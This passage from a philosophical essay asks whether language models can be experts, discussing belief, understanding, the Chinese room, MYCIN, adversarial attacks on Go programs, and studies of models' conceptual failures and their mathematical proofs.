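For now, let a language model's "beliefs" be whatever it would answer if asked. In most academic domains, current models then easily have more true beliefs than most people do. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that leading models match or exceed human performance on tests of graduate-level science and on various professional exams, which most people would fail.

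A model will answer questions about almost anything, so it has more false beliefs about most subjects than a person who never thinks about them. This is no more damaging to its expertise than to that of an oncologist, who has more false beliefs about cancer than someone who never thinks about it. The model's ratio of true to false answers matters more, and has to be measured separately in each domain. Nobody can say exactly where the absolute threshold for expertise lies, but if an ordinary human specialist meets it, so does a model with as many true beliefs and as good a ratio.

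Machines also make the reverse of Watson's case possible. If ten billion copies of a model that knows more medicine than the average doctor were running, and each copy counted as a member of the population, the average doctor would no longer know more medicine than most of the population. The doctor would therefore stop being an expert without forgetting anything. Comparing people only with the untrained avoids this result too.

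Sceptics suspect that language models are like Denny when they face new questions. Millière and Buckner compare this suspicion with the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that holds conversations by looking up every reply in a gigantic database. They answer that language models memorise some passages word for word, but can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text that was not in their training data. The models that proved long-open conjectures in 2026 can't have memorised the proofs, because nobody had written them.

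A model that searches the web and repeats a specialist's answer is in Max's position, at least for that question. Many models can both search and work out answers themselves, so their expertise depends on whether they can answer without the specialist when they need to.

Goldman also distinguishes between a domain's primary and secondary questions. Primary questions are the ones its researchers want to answer, such as what causes a disease. Secondary questions are about the existing evidence and what prominent researchers think of it. In his strong sense, an expert has extensive true beliefs about both. Someone who knows the literature thoroughly but is largely wrong about the primary questions is an expert only in a weak sense. Training on large amounts of text seems to suit language models especially well to secondary questions, so in some domains a model could be an expert only in the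 weak sense.

### Do language models believe anything?

All of this took "belief" loosely. Taken strictly, the word gives us a short argument against machine experts:

1. An expert must have true beliefs about the domain.
2. Language models have no beliefs.
3. So language models are not experts.

People often accept the second premise because developers train language models to predict text. *Are language models rational?* asks whether a model just predicts text reliably, without regard to what the text means.

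*Are language models rational?* (2024) also notes that truth is the standard of correctness for belief, so a system with no regard for truth would seem to have no beliefs.

Millière and Buckner call one version of this reasoning the "redescription fallacy". It treats the training goal as a full description of what the trained system does. It also leaves out later training, some of which favours factually accurate answers.

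*Are language models rational?* sets out an equally short argument for the other side. Models reliably answer that Paris is the capital of France, so we naturally say they know it. Knowing something involves believing it, so models have beliefs. This won't persuade a sceptic, who can say that we use "know" loosely here, as when we say that a thermostat knows the room is cold.

A more promising reply draws on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who treated belief as a set of dispositions. To believe that the ice is thin is to be prone to say so, warn others, infer that a heavy man might fall through, and skate carefully. Nothing further has to happen inside you. On this view, a language model believes that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy if it reliably says so however you word the question, draws the right conclusions about pregnant patients, and doesn't prescribe it to them when acting as an agent.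 We can then test the second premise.

The evidence on whether language models have beliefs is mixed. Millière and Buckner report that models' answers can change with the wording of a prompt, which counts against stable beliefs. They also describe Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for a belief-like state inside a model: it should track the truth, be logically consistent, be detectable by the same method across domains, and guide the model's output. Levinstein and Herrmann tested popular methods of finding such states with probes, simple programs that learn to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Probes that worked on one set of statements did worse than chance on their negations. They had apparently learned to detect something that merely correlates with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia. This failure of the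 probes leaves open whether the models have beliefs that a better method would find.

### Telling belief from fact

In November 2025 *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a study of a related ability, distinguishing belief from knowledge and fact. James Zou and Mirac Suzgun led it, according to Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify* reports that 24 models answered 13,000 questions, and that the most recent models were more than 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones. They had more trouble with sentences that began "I believe that". The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), warns that models may not reliably acknowledge a user's incorrect beliefs.

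In one of the tasks, a user states a belief and then asks whether he holds it. The right answer is always "yes", even if the belief is false, but models answered "no" more often when it was false. The task tests whether models keep track of someone else's beliefs, so the result isn't evidence that they have no beliefs of their own. That skill matters for expertise, since a doctor needs to notice a patient's false beliefs, and Goldman's secondary questions include what other researchers think, rightly or wrongly.

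Some newer models still have the problem. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) gave the same task to ten models anyone can download, including some from 2026. With the verb "believe", the models were on average 28 percentage points less accurate when the user's belief was false than when it was true. The gap grew to 50 points for "vaguely remember" and reversed for "seriously doubt". One of the 2026 models, Qwen 3.5 9B, got 63% right across true and false beliefs, while the older and similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B got 74%.

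Nguyen and Salim think the models mostly confuse one task with another: they check whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. When a model's written reasoning fact-checked a false claim, it gave the right answer only 25% of the time, compared with 76% otherwise. Telling the models not to fact-check raised their accuracy on false beliefs from 48% to 81%, averaged over four verbs including "believe" and "think". Telling them that they had to fact-check lowered it to 37%. So the models can often do the task, but don't do it by default. (Nguyen and Salim did not test closed frontier models, the strongest systems that companies keep on their own servers, and they say these may behave differently.)

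If anything, a model that corrects a false claim when nobody asked it to seems to have a view of its own. But changing the verb had a large effect, which shows how much a model's answers can depend on wording, and stable dispositions shouldn't depend on it so much.

Someone who still denies that models have beliefs could reject the *first* premise instead. Ferreira Filho reports that Coady treats expertise as being well informed, whatever the expert believes. Imagine a man who thinks the earth is flat and has learned all of geophysics in order to refute it. If you ask him what a geophysicist would say about an earthquake, he will answer as well as a geophysicist. But if you ask him what shape the earth is, he will say it is flat. A sincere geophysicist will tell you the truth in both cases, so you don't have to know how to phrase the question. This is largely why experts' beliefs matter to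 the people who consult them, and a model can offer the same benefit only where its answers stay true when the question is reworded.

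## Whether expertise requires understanding

Denny, the ski instructor who memorised 10,000 answers about physiology, can say which answer is right but not why. Many philosophers think that is why he isn't an expert. If so, a large store of true answers isn't enough to make a machine an expert either.

### What understanding is

Grapefruit juice is risky for people who take simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. You can learn this from a leaflet. A pharmacist who understands why also knows that the juice disables an enzyme in the gut wall that normally breaks down much of the drug before it reaches the blood, so the patient in effect gets a much larger dose. She can therefore work out that the juice would matter far less if such a drug were injected, because the drug would bypass the gut. When a new drug comes out, she knows to ask whether the same enzyme breaks it down.

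Understanding something, in this sense, means grasping why it holds, what would change if conditions changed, and how to apply it to a new case. Understanding comes in degrees. Croce, following the philosopher Catherine Elgin, distinguishes its breadth (how well you can fit a belief into a wider body of beliefs), its depth (how many beliefs and non-obvious connections that body contains) and its significance (whether you can tell which truths matter).

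Philosophers disagree about what understanding is. Malfatti describes two of the disputes in *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding* (2025). In the first, explanationists hold that understanding a phenomenon is being able to explain it correctly, while objectualists think there is more to it. On one influential objectualist view, understanding depends on how coherent your whole system of thought is. In the second, reductionists hold that understanding is just a kind of knowledge, so that you understand more as you learn more facts, and their opponents deny this.

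You can learn a fact by taking someone's word for it. If a reliable pharmacist tells you to avoid grapefruit juice, you then know that you should avoid it. But Eder and Brössel note that you can't get understanding merely by relying on someone's word. Suppose the pharmacist also tells you about the enzyme. You can repeat her explanation, and you may even know that it is correct. But if you can't work out what follows for an injected drug, you have only learned a second fact. If she tells you that answer too, you have only learned a third, because understanding requires you to see the connection for yourself at some point.

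A teacher can help a great deal with this. In an example of Malfatti's, a pupil sees flamingos at Lake Constance and assumes that they escaped from a zoo. The teacher suggests that they settled there because the winters have become milder. She points out that the class is wearing shirts outdoors in mid-November, and reminds the pupil of the green parrots in the schoolyard. She chooses these facts to fit what the pupil already believes, but the pupil still has to put them together. (Reductionists can be more relaxed about this. Malfatti grants that if understanding were only knowing an explanation, an accurate enough ChatGPT could obviously pass it on.)

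The philosopher Ernest Sosa says that we defer to others for correct information on practical questions, but on questions of value we want to understand for ourselves why an answer is right. Kallestrup and Cavasin, in *Epistemic Deferral, Gnoseology and Intellectual Ethics*, think this division is too simple. Either way, a patient who doesn't care why a juice is dangerous with her medicine still needs a pharmacist who knows, because the leaflet may not cover her case.

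### Understanding and progress in a field

Croce brings understanding into his account of expertise by asking what experts are for. He thinks that defining experts by their ability to help laypeople with problems they can't solve alone counts too many people as experts. A grandmother with a vague idea of zoology can teach her grandson how fish breathe, and a friend who has just taken a beginners' course can teach you some Portuguese, but neither is an expert. The definition may also exclude a chemist who makes important discoveries but can't explain them to laypeople, even though she is clearly an expert.

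Croce himself holds that experts are people who can advance their field by answering its open questions. This requires understanding the field better than most people do, because you can't make progress without grasping how its parts connect and which problems others have already solved. It also requires what he calls research-oriented abilities, such as curiosity, creativity, thoroughness, perseverance and intellectual courage. To show that understanding isn't enough without these abilities, he imagines an outstanding scholar who keeps her memory after a car accident but can no longer do research or take in new information. She still understands her field better than most people do, but on Croce's account she is no longer an expert because she can't contribute to it.

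Many people would disagree with that verdict, and Eder and Brössel raise a broader worry about requiring experts to advance science. A high standard would exclude most doctors, engineers and architects, who use science without adding to it, while a low one would include almost anyone who knows something others don't. Croce could reply that a doctor who works out a puzzling case answers a new question, though only about one patient. But then "advancing the field" means little more than handling new cases, which Goldman already required.

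All these people seem more likely to have understanding in common than research. A family doctor who never publishes still needs to know why a treatment works, or she may not notice when it won't work for a particular patient.

### Ramanujan

Grundmann denies that experts need understanding at all. His counterexample, which Eder and Brössel discuss, is the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. In 1913 Ramanujan, who was largely self-taught, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy pages of theorems, mostly without proofs. Grundmann suggests that Ramanujan had no mathematical understanding, because he couldn't provide proofs in the form that mathematicians then required. But Grundmann still counts him as an expert, because his insights reliably led him to new theorems.

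Eder and Brössel reply that Ramanujan, as Hardy described him, seems a perfect example of someone who *grasped* mathematics. Grundmann's argument seems to confuse understanding with the ability to prove things. A computer program that checks proofs can confirm that every step follows from earlier ones, but nobody supposes that it therefore grasps the idea behind the proof. Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, hold that understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it. If someone can have a proof without understanding it, it isn't so strange that someone might understand a piece of mathematics without having a proof.

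Ramanujan's mistakes fit this reply too. Some of his early claims about prime numbers were wrong, and Hardy later traced the errors to an area of mathematics that Ramanujan hadn't learned. His results were less reliable where he lacked understanding, as we would expect if his understanding was producing them.

For a real counterexample, we would have to take the grasp away. Imagine a man who wakes up every morning with a new theorem in his head. The theorems are always true, but he has no idea how one bears on another, or what would become of any of them if you changed an assumption. Mathematicians would be delighted to have him around. But they would probably treat him as an oracle, and think of the experts as the people who could make sense of what he told them. (Anyone who is happy to call a thermometer an expert on temperature won't mind calling him an expert on mathematics.)

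### The argument against machine experts

Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine use the requirement of understanding against machines in *Experts or Authorities?*. They rely on virtue epistemology, an approach that explains knowledge by the abilities and intellectual character of whoever has it. Their argument comes to this:

1. An expert must understand the domain.
2. An expert must also have certain intellectual abilities.
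3. AI systems do not understand the domains in which they perform well.
4. AI systems do not have those abilities.
5. So AI systems are not experts.

The argument is stronger than it looks, because its conclusion follows if machines lack either understanding or the abilities. It is also broad enough to cover language models, which *New Publication*, a notice from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, includes among the systems that can't be experts.

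Ramanujan's case doesn't refute the claim that experts must understand their domain, but Croce's reason for the claim is less secure for machines than for people. He argued that nobody can advance a field without understanding it. In 2026, language models advanced mathematics by proving long-open conjectures. If they understood some mathematics, then AI systems sometimes understand the domains they do well in. Otherwise, it is possible to advance a field without understanding it, and anyone who wants to keep the requirement needs another reason for it.

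Another reason might be that understanding protects you when conditions change. Someone who knows why a rule holds, rather than having only seen it work, can tell when it will stop holding. This is a good reason to want understanding in the people we rely on. But it makes understanding valuable for what it does, so a machine that coped equally well without understanding would give us the same protection. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) takes the view that an AI system's outputs can be justified without any understanding, so long as the system reliably tracks the truth. That might make the system an authority, even if not an expert.

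The required abilities, if they resemble Croce's, differ in how clearly a machine can have them and in how much they matter to expertise. An AI agent can be thorough and persistent in the sense that it checks every case and keeps going for days. Croce describes courage as defending your view in the face of potential harm, and it is hard to say what would harm a program. But a mathematician who has led a perfectly safe life seems no less of an expert for it. Curiosity matters more, because it leads people to ask good questions. A system that only worked on problems people gave it would lack a real part of what researchers do, but much less of what pharmacists do, since patients bring them the questions.

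No single argument can establish that AI systems in general don't understand, because the systems differ. A diagnostic classifier can't give reasons for its answers, but a language model will answer questions about why something holds and what would change under different conditions, and the sceptic has to explain those answers away. In the abstract that appears in Radboud University's *New publication on Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Understanding*, Barman, Caron, Claassen and de Regt say there is currently no good way to measure scientific understanding in people or AI systems, and they work towards a common benchmark for both. The kind of understanding de Regt has in mind doesn't depend on subjective awareness, according to Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, so it doesn't rule machines out from the start.

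Other accounts are harder for a machine to satisfy. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, Stuart (2025) thinks that the practical understanding that lets you achieve your aims requires skills you are responsible for having, and that in science the development of those skills has to be praiseworthy. It isn't obvious that a language model deserves any praise for its training. But suppose two pharmacists answer every question about changed conditions equally well, and only one of them had to work at it. We might admire her more, but it would be odd to say that only she understands pharmacy.

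Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, presumes that current AI systems have no genuine mental states and calls the ones that act like experts "pseudoexperts", while acknowledging that some philosophers disagree. If understanding is a mental state, that presumption settles the matter. It is less clear that understanding requires *belief*, which was the sticking point for truth-based accounts. Malfatti describes Lilith, who teaches the theory of human-caused climate change without accepting it. Lilith knows her way around the theory and can draw conclusions from it that nobody has drawn before. It would be strange to say she doesn't understand it. So even if language models believe nothing, it doesn't follow straight away that they understand nothing. (Lilith does have beliefs about what the theory implies, so the sceptic isn't out of moves.)

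### A joint expert

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine do leave room for expertise that involves a machine. They use the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can be spread over people and their tools. They argue that when a person successfully appropriates an AI system, roughly by making it part of how she thinks, the two form a hybrid agent that can be an expert. An example might be a hurricane forecaster who has learned when the AI model's predicted track is likely to jump and corrects for it.

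It is harder to say where the hybrid's understanding comes from. Suppose the model correctly predicts a storm's track, the forecaster would have got it wrong alone, and she can't tell why the model did better. The pair is more accurate than she is, but it doesn't seem to understand the storm any better than she did. If experts need understanding, the model has improved the pair's results without making the pair more of an expert. The hybrid looks more convincing as an expert when she knows the model's weaknesses well enough to overrule it at the right times, which neither could do alone.

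There is also a dispute about responsibility. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, considers the idea that a scientist and an AI application form one extended agent, and that the scientist takes responsibility for the whole even though she can't see how the AI part works. Koskinen argues that this idea conflicts with the usual account of how scientists trust one another. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that people can take appropriate responsibility for opaque systems, and points out that human beings are opaque in similar ways. For example, a hospital takes responsibility for a dermatologist's diagnoses, though nobody there, including the dermatologist, could say exactly how she recognises a rash.

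### The Chinese room

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument against inferring understanding from performance. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a huge rule book in English. People outside pass him questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules, and copies out other shapes to pass back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker. But the man doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

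Many critics reply that the man is the wrong place to look. He is one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes, and the whole system might understand Chinese although he doesn't. After all, no single neuron in your brain understands English. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The critics say this doesn't follow either, because something in the man's head might understand Chinese without his knowing about it. (Ferrario and colleagues also hold that a whole can be an expert when its AI part isn't, but they can add that another part of it, the human, does understand.)

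Other critics suggest putting the program in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbol for a hamburger has some connection with hamburgers. Searle replied that the signals from the cameras would reach the man as more symbols he didn't understand.

Searle's argument is about knowing what words mean, and it isn't obvious that it applies to expertise. Suppose we send the pharmacist's questions into the room and get correct answers, even about drugs invented after the rule book was written. Something in the rules must then function like the statement "this enzyme breaks down that drug", although the man doesn't know it is there. Searle would say that the room still doesn't understand pharmacy, because the symbols mean nothing to anyone inside it. Someone who thinks that understanding doesn't require awareness could say that the room does understand pharmacy.

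### The lookup-table machine

The rule book might contain a lot of pharmacy in some usable form, but Blockhead, a machine imagined by Ned Block that looks up every reply, doesn't. In the version Block described in 1981, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When you type something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as yours has and types the next line. It converses as sensibly as its programmers would, but all the intelligence belongs to the programmers.

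Nobody could build a machine that stores every sensible conversation. Even if conversations were only 100 words long and each word had ten sensible continuations, there would be 10^100 possible conversations, but the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. A language model with a trillion (10^12) parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can't be storing all these conversations one by one. It has to use patterns that many conversations share.

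This doesn't refute Block, whose argument only requires that the machine be conceivable. If it is, then good answers don't amount to understanding, and defining understanding by performance is a mistake. Good answers can still be evidence of understanding, just as symptoms are evidence of a disease without being the disease itself.

But showing that a system isn't a lookup table doesn't show that it understands. A pocket calculator multiplies by following a short procedure, not by looking up stored products, and few people would say it understands multiplication. With a language model, we want to know which regularities it exploits. Its answers about grapefruit juice might come from something that works like knowledge of the enzyme, or just from which words often occur together. The difference should show up in questions like the one about the injected drug, which is why researchers test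 models on altered and unfamiliar problems.

### Two verdicts on language models

In February 2026 *Nature* published an article by Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that language models already have human-level intelligence. According to a passage that a reader quotes in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, the article starts from a common informal definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Breadth makes a better case for intelligence than success at a single task, because a machine that does one thing well may have found a trick, but it would need a great many tricks to do almost everything.

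The same reader objects that a big enough lookup table would also meet the definition. We infer that other people are intelligent from what they say, but we also know that they have human brains and went to school. We don't have this background knowledge about a computer. The reader compares the problem to buying fruit. A quick look is usually enough to tell you that something grew on a plant, but not if you know that many people have been working hard to make convincing fakes.

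This seems partly right. Developers do train models on writing by people who understand things, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that a model's visible reasoning encourages people to see it as humanlike and to defer to it. But if you suspect that an apple is fake, you can cut it open or plant the seeds. Similarly, if a model may only be imitating understanding, that is a reason to use more demanding tests, and the more of them it passes, the harder it is to dismiss as a fake.

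Even if Chen and colleagues are right, their conclusion is about intelligence rather than expertise. In the article, AI doesn't have to match number theorists at number theory or physicists at physics, because no human has mastered all these fields. Another reader complains about this standard. It is reasonable for judging whether a model is as intelligent as a person, since most people can't do number theory, but it leaves open whether the model is an expert in number theory.

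Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, deny that language models form beliefs or build up a model of the world. They describe a language model's writing as a random walk. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. It picks one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. No step checks whether the text is true. The walk can produce true or false sentences, and what looks like a conclusion is only the point where it stopped. On their view, a larger model estimates the probabilities better but still generates text in the same way.

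This accurately describes how the text comes out, but it leaves open how the model arrives at the probabilities, which is what the argument is about. After "If the patient receives the drug by injection, the effect of grapefruit juice will be", something has to make "small" more probable than "large". That could be a count of which words tend to occur together or an internal model of how drugs reach the blood, and the description fits both. It could even describe the pharmacist, since at each point in her sentence some words are more likely to come next than others.

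Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that nothing inside a model separates true continuations from false ones. This is an empirical claim, so the formula can't establish it, and probes for such a difference have given mixed results. They add that a model's output is grounded only when its probabilities happen to match the facts or when some external mechanism constrains it. But a long proof has to be right at every step. If a model can produce such proofs for problems nobody had solved, we should want to know why its probabilities match the facts so well. One possible explanation is that it understands some of the mathematics.

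Their detailed comparison of people and models is more persuasive. They divide human judgement into seven stages, from taking in the situation to weighing values, and argue that a model does something different at each. At the first stage, a person hears tone of voice and sees faces, while a model usually gets only text. It may therefore take sarcasm literally, or read "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark. They grant that recent models are better at this, though usually still worse than people. Missing such cues would be a serious handicap for a psychiatrist, but would matter much less to a number theorist, who can check a proof without them.

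## What tests and discoveries show about machine understanding

A system without understanding should tend to fail on unusual cases and on questions about causes. Researchers have looked for these failures since the 1970s.

Test results can overstate or understate a system's ability. Millière and Buckner point out that a system can answer correctly without using the ability being tested, for instance because the test questions were in its training data. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to that ability, much as a student who knows the answer may misread the exam question.

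### MYCIN and its missing model of disease

MYCIN, the Stanford program that recommended antibiotics, eventually contained about 500 rules. One of them, in ordinary English, was that if a bacterium is gram-positive (it holds a certain purple stain), is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence that it is a streptococcus. The rule had a strength of 0.7, on a scale where 1 is certainty. The program worked backwards from its goal. To find out whether the patient had a streptococcus, it looked up the rules with that conclusion and checked their conditions, either through further rules or by asking the doctor. If a second rule supported the same conclusion with a strength of 0.4, the program closed 0.4 of the remaining gap to certainty, for a combined strength of 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82.

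In a test that Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979, eight specialists in infectious disease judged proposed treatments for ten patients with meningitis, without knowing who or what had proposed them. They rated the computer program MYCIN's proposals acceptable 65% of the time. Five Stanford faculty members scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and a medical student scored 30%. On these ratings alone, MYCIN was as good as the faculty members at this one task.

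The people who worked on MYCIN knew that it had rules without the reasons behind them. William Clancey, who tried to use the rules to teach medical students, gave an example in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983). One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight, because the drug binds to growing teeth and bones and can stain the teeth permanently. A doctor who knows this can see that stained teeth might be worth accepting if nothing else will save the child. MYCIN couldn't work out when to break the rule because it had no model of how diseases and drugs act on the body.

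The computer scientist John McCarthy gave a worse example. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the gut, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die first, because cholera kills by draining the body of fluid.

Anyone could find these gaps by reading the rules, but researchers have to test a neural network to find its gaps, because nobody can read it in the same way.

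### Superhuman Go programs that lose to bad players

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a publicly available program, plays far better than any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. Their program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

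The attacking program was bad at Go, and amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring before KataGo protected it. Human experts learned to do this without a computer's help and consistently beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training, and the new versions defended well against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers. One used a bigger ring and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo did a great deal of search. Another used no ring and won 91% against the December 2023 version at a lower but still superhuman search setting.

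Tseng and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. In the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The resulting program rarely lost to the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computing power, beat it 81% of the time at a superhuman setting. The training did help, since the same attacker won only 4% of games when the defended program searched eight times as many positions. The second defence, a Go program built on a different kind of neural network, lost 78% of its games to a ring attack. No published test seems to cover anything newer than the May 2024 network, so later versions may be better or worse.

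Someone who understands why a group of stones is safe can apply the same reasoning whether the group forms a ring or any other shape. To a human player, the variations that beat the retrained programs look much alike and are about equally easy to defend against. KataGo's judgement of which groups are safe is superb in ordinary games, but it seems to depend on something that usually accompanies safety and doesn't in these positions. This gap is fairly specific, and it would be odd to conclude from it that a program that beats every professional understands nothing about Go.

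### Right answers from wrong models

Unlike a program that plays Go, a language model can be asked to explain a concept, so researchers can test whether it can also use the concepts it explains. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. The researchers then asked each model to use the concepts it had defined correctly, by classifying examples, producing new ones and editing existing ones.

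The models got about 28% of the classification questions wrong. The published figure is 55%, on a scale where 100% means no better than guessing. They also failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

The researchers call this "potemkin" understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. Their main point is that an exam that works for people is a valid test of a model only if the model's possible misunderstandings are like ours. People misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and also write bad haikus, so an examiner can detect the mistake with one or two questions. But if a model can misunderstand haikus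 in ways that no person would, it might answer those questions correctly and still go wrong elsewhere.

The seven models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on newer ones. The results already varied with the type of model. When the researchers asked models whether examples they had produced themselves fit the concept, GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so in under 2%. That improvement didn't carry over to a further test, in which o3-mini often disagreed with its own answers to questions it had written.

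Two of the same researchers worked on a study with a cleaner standard of correctness. The astronomer Johannes Kepler worked out in the early 1600s that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force of gravity,

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a neural network on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions of orbits were nearly perfect. They then gave it some examples of the forces on planets and trained it further to predict the rest.

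This should have been easy if the network had been using something like Newton's law. Its predictions implied a nonsensical law, and a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the implied force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple program that had access to the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, they recovered Newton's law every time.

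They also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data surely included Newton's law many times. Each model received a planet's positions and a few of the force values, without being told that they were forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. The models may only have failed to recognise which law they needed, but recognising when a law applies is part of understanding it.

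The network's failure depended on how it had been trained. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained networks of the same general type on continuous coordinates instead of dividing space into thousands of bins, and added noise to keep small errors from compounding. They then looked for physical quantities in the networks' internal activity. When given the last 100 positions, a network represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, in line with Kepler's description of orbits. When given only the last two, it represented the force almost perfectly instead.

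The Newtonian network was the *worse* of the two at predicting orbits far ahead, because fitting an ellipse to many points copes better with noise. So if you had chosen between them by their predictions, you would have picked the one without the force law. (The researchers limited the network to two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need no more. It is less clear how anyone would choose the right limit for a domain whose laws are unknown.)

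The most recent of these studies, *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), gave seven language models a task closer to medicine. Each simulated organism had 20 invented genes and a hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The models could run experiments by raising, lowering or blocking genes, and then had to name the fault and propose a change that would make the organism healthy. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both cured all 20 organisms of medium difficulty, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 55% of them and Sonnet 35%. All seven models did better at curing than at diagnosing.

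That gap is partly expected, since several changes may cure an organism but only one diagnosis is correct. The models' use of evidence is more revealing. Where experiments could distinguish the true fault from a rival, the models ran at least one such experiment in 91% of sessions before making a diagnosis, but then got the diagnosis right only 30% of the time. To find out why, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models a complete record of experiments. When the record included the results expected from each of two possible faults, the models picked the right fault 88% to 100% of the time. When they had to work out the expected results themselves, they picked correctly only 51% to 74% of the time.

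Predicting what you would see if a given cause were operating is very close to what philosophers mean by understanding, so failures here are stronger evidence of a gap than a wrong rhyme is. But the models often made the right predictions, so the gap is one of degree. Stronger models than these seven came out later in 2026 and may do better.

### Looking inside

Some of the best evidence against the gap comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. In an experiment that Kenneth Li and colleagues published in 2022, a network learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or shown a board. The researchers could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered this activity to represent a different board, the network switched to moves that were legal on that board.

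The second step is important because, as Millière and Buckner note, finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. In another of their examples, researchers erased the information about whether a noun was singular or plural from a language model's activity, and the model got worse at choosing between "is" and "are". So the model had been relying on that information.

This makes it hard to say that such networks only continue familiar sequences. But their internal model of the board may still be limited. Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks that nearly always chose legal moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained mistakes, yet frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had apparently kept little more information about the board than their original task required.

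AlphaZero seems to have had concepts that human experts lacked. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its internal activity for patterns that accompanied its choice of one line of play over another. They kept only the patterns that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that another program could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and did better on new positions afterwards.

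Four grandmasters are a small sample, and without a comparison group, some of their improvement may have come from practice. Still, they could apply what they learned to positions they hadn't seen, so AlphaZero's play must have contained something more general than a lookup table of good moves.

KataGo learned much as AlphaZero did, by playing against itself. Systems of this type can therefore have both concepts that are new to grandmasters and weaknesses that an amateur can see. These are compatible if a system can understand a game partially.

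### The proofs of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Their proofs are a new kind of evidence in the debate about machine understanding because a proof, unlike a chess move or a predicted orbit, gives reasons for its conclusion.

On October 6, OpenAI released an AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about colouring the dots in a network where each line between two dots has a rule by which the colour at one end fixes the colour at the other. If it is possible to satisfy every rule, a colouring is easy to find. You choose a colour for one dot, follow the lines, and start again with another colour if you run into a contradiction. The conjecture holds that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to tell a network in which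 you can satisfy nearly all the rules from one in which you can satisfy hardly any. NP-hard means at least as hard as a huge class of problems that nobody can solve quickly.

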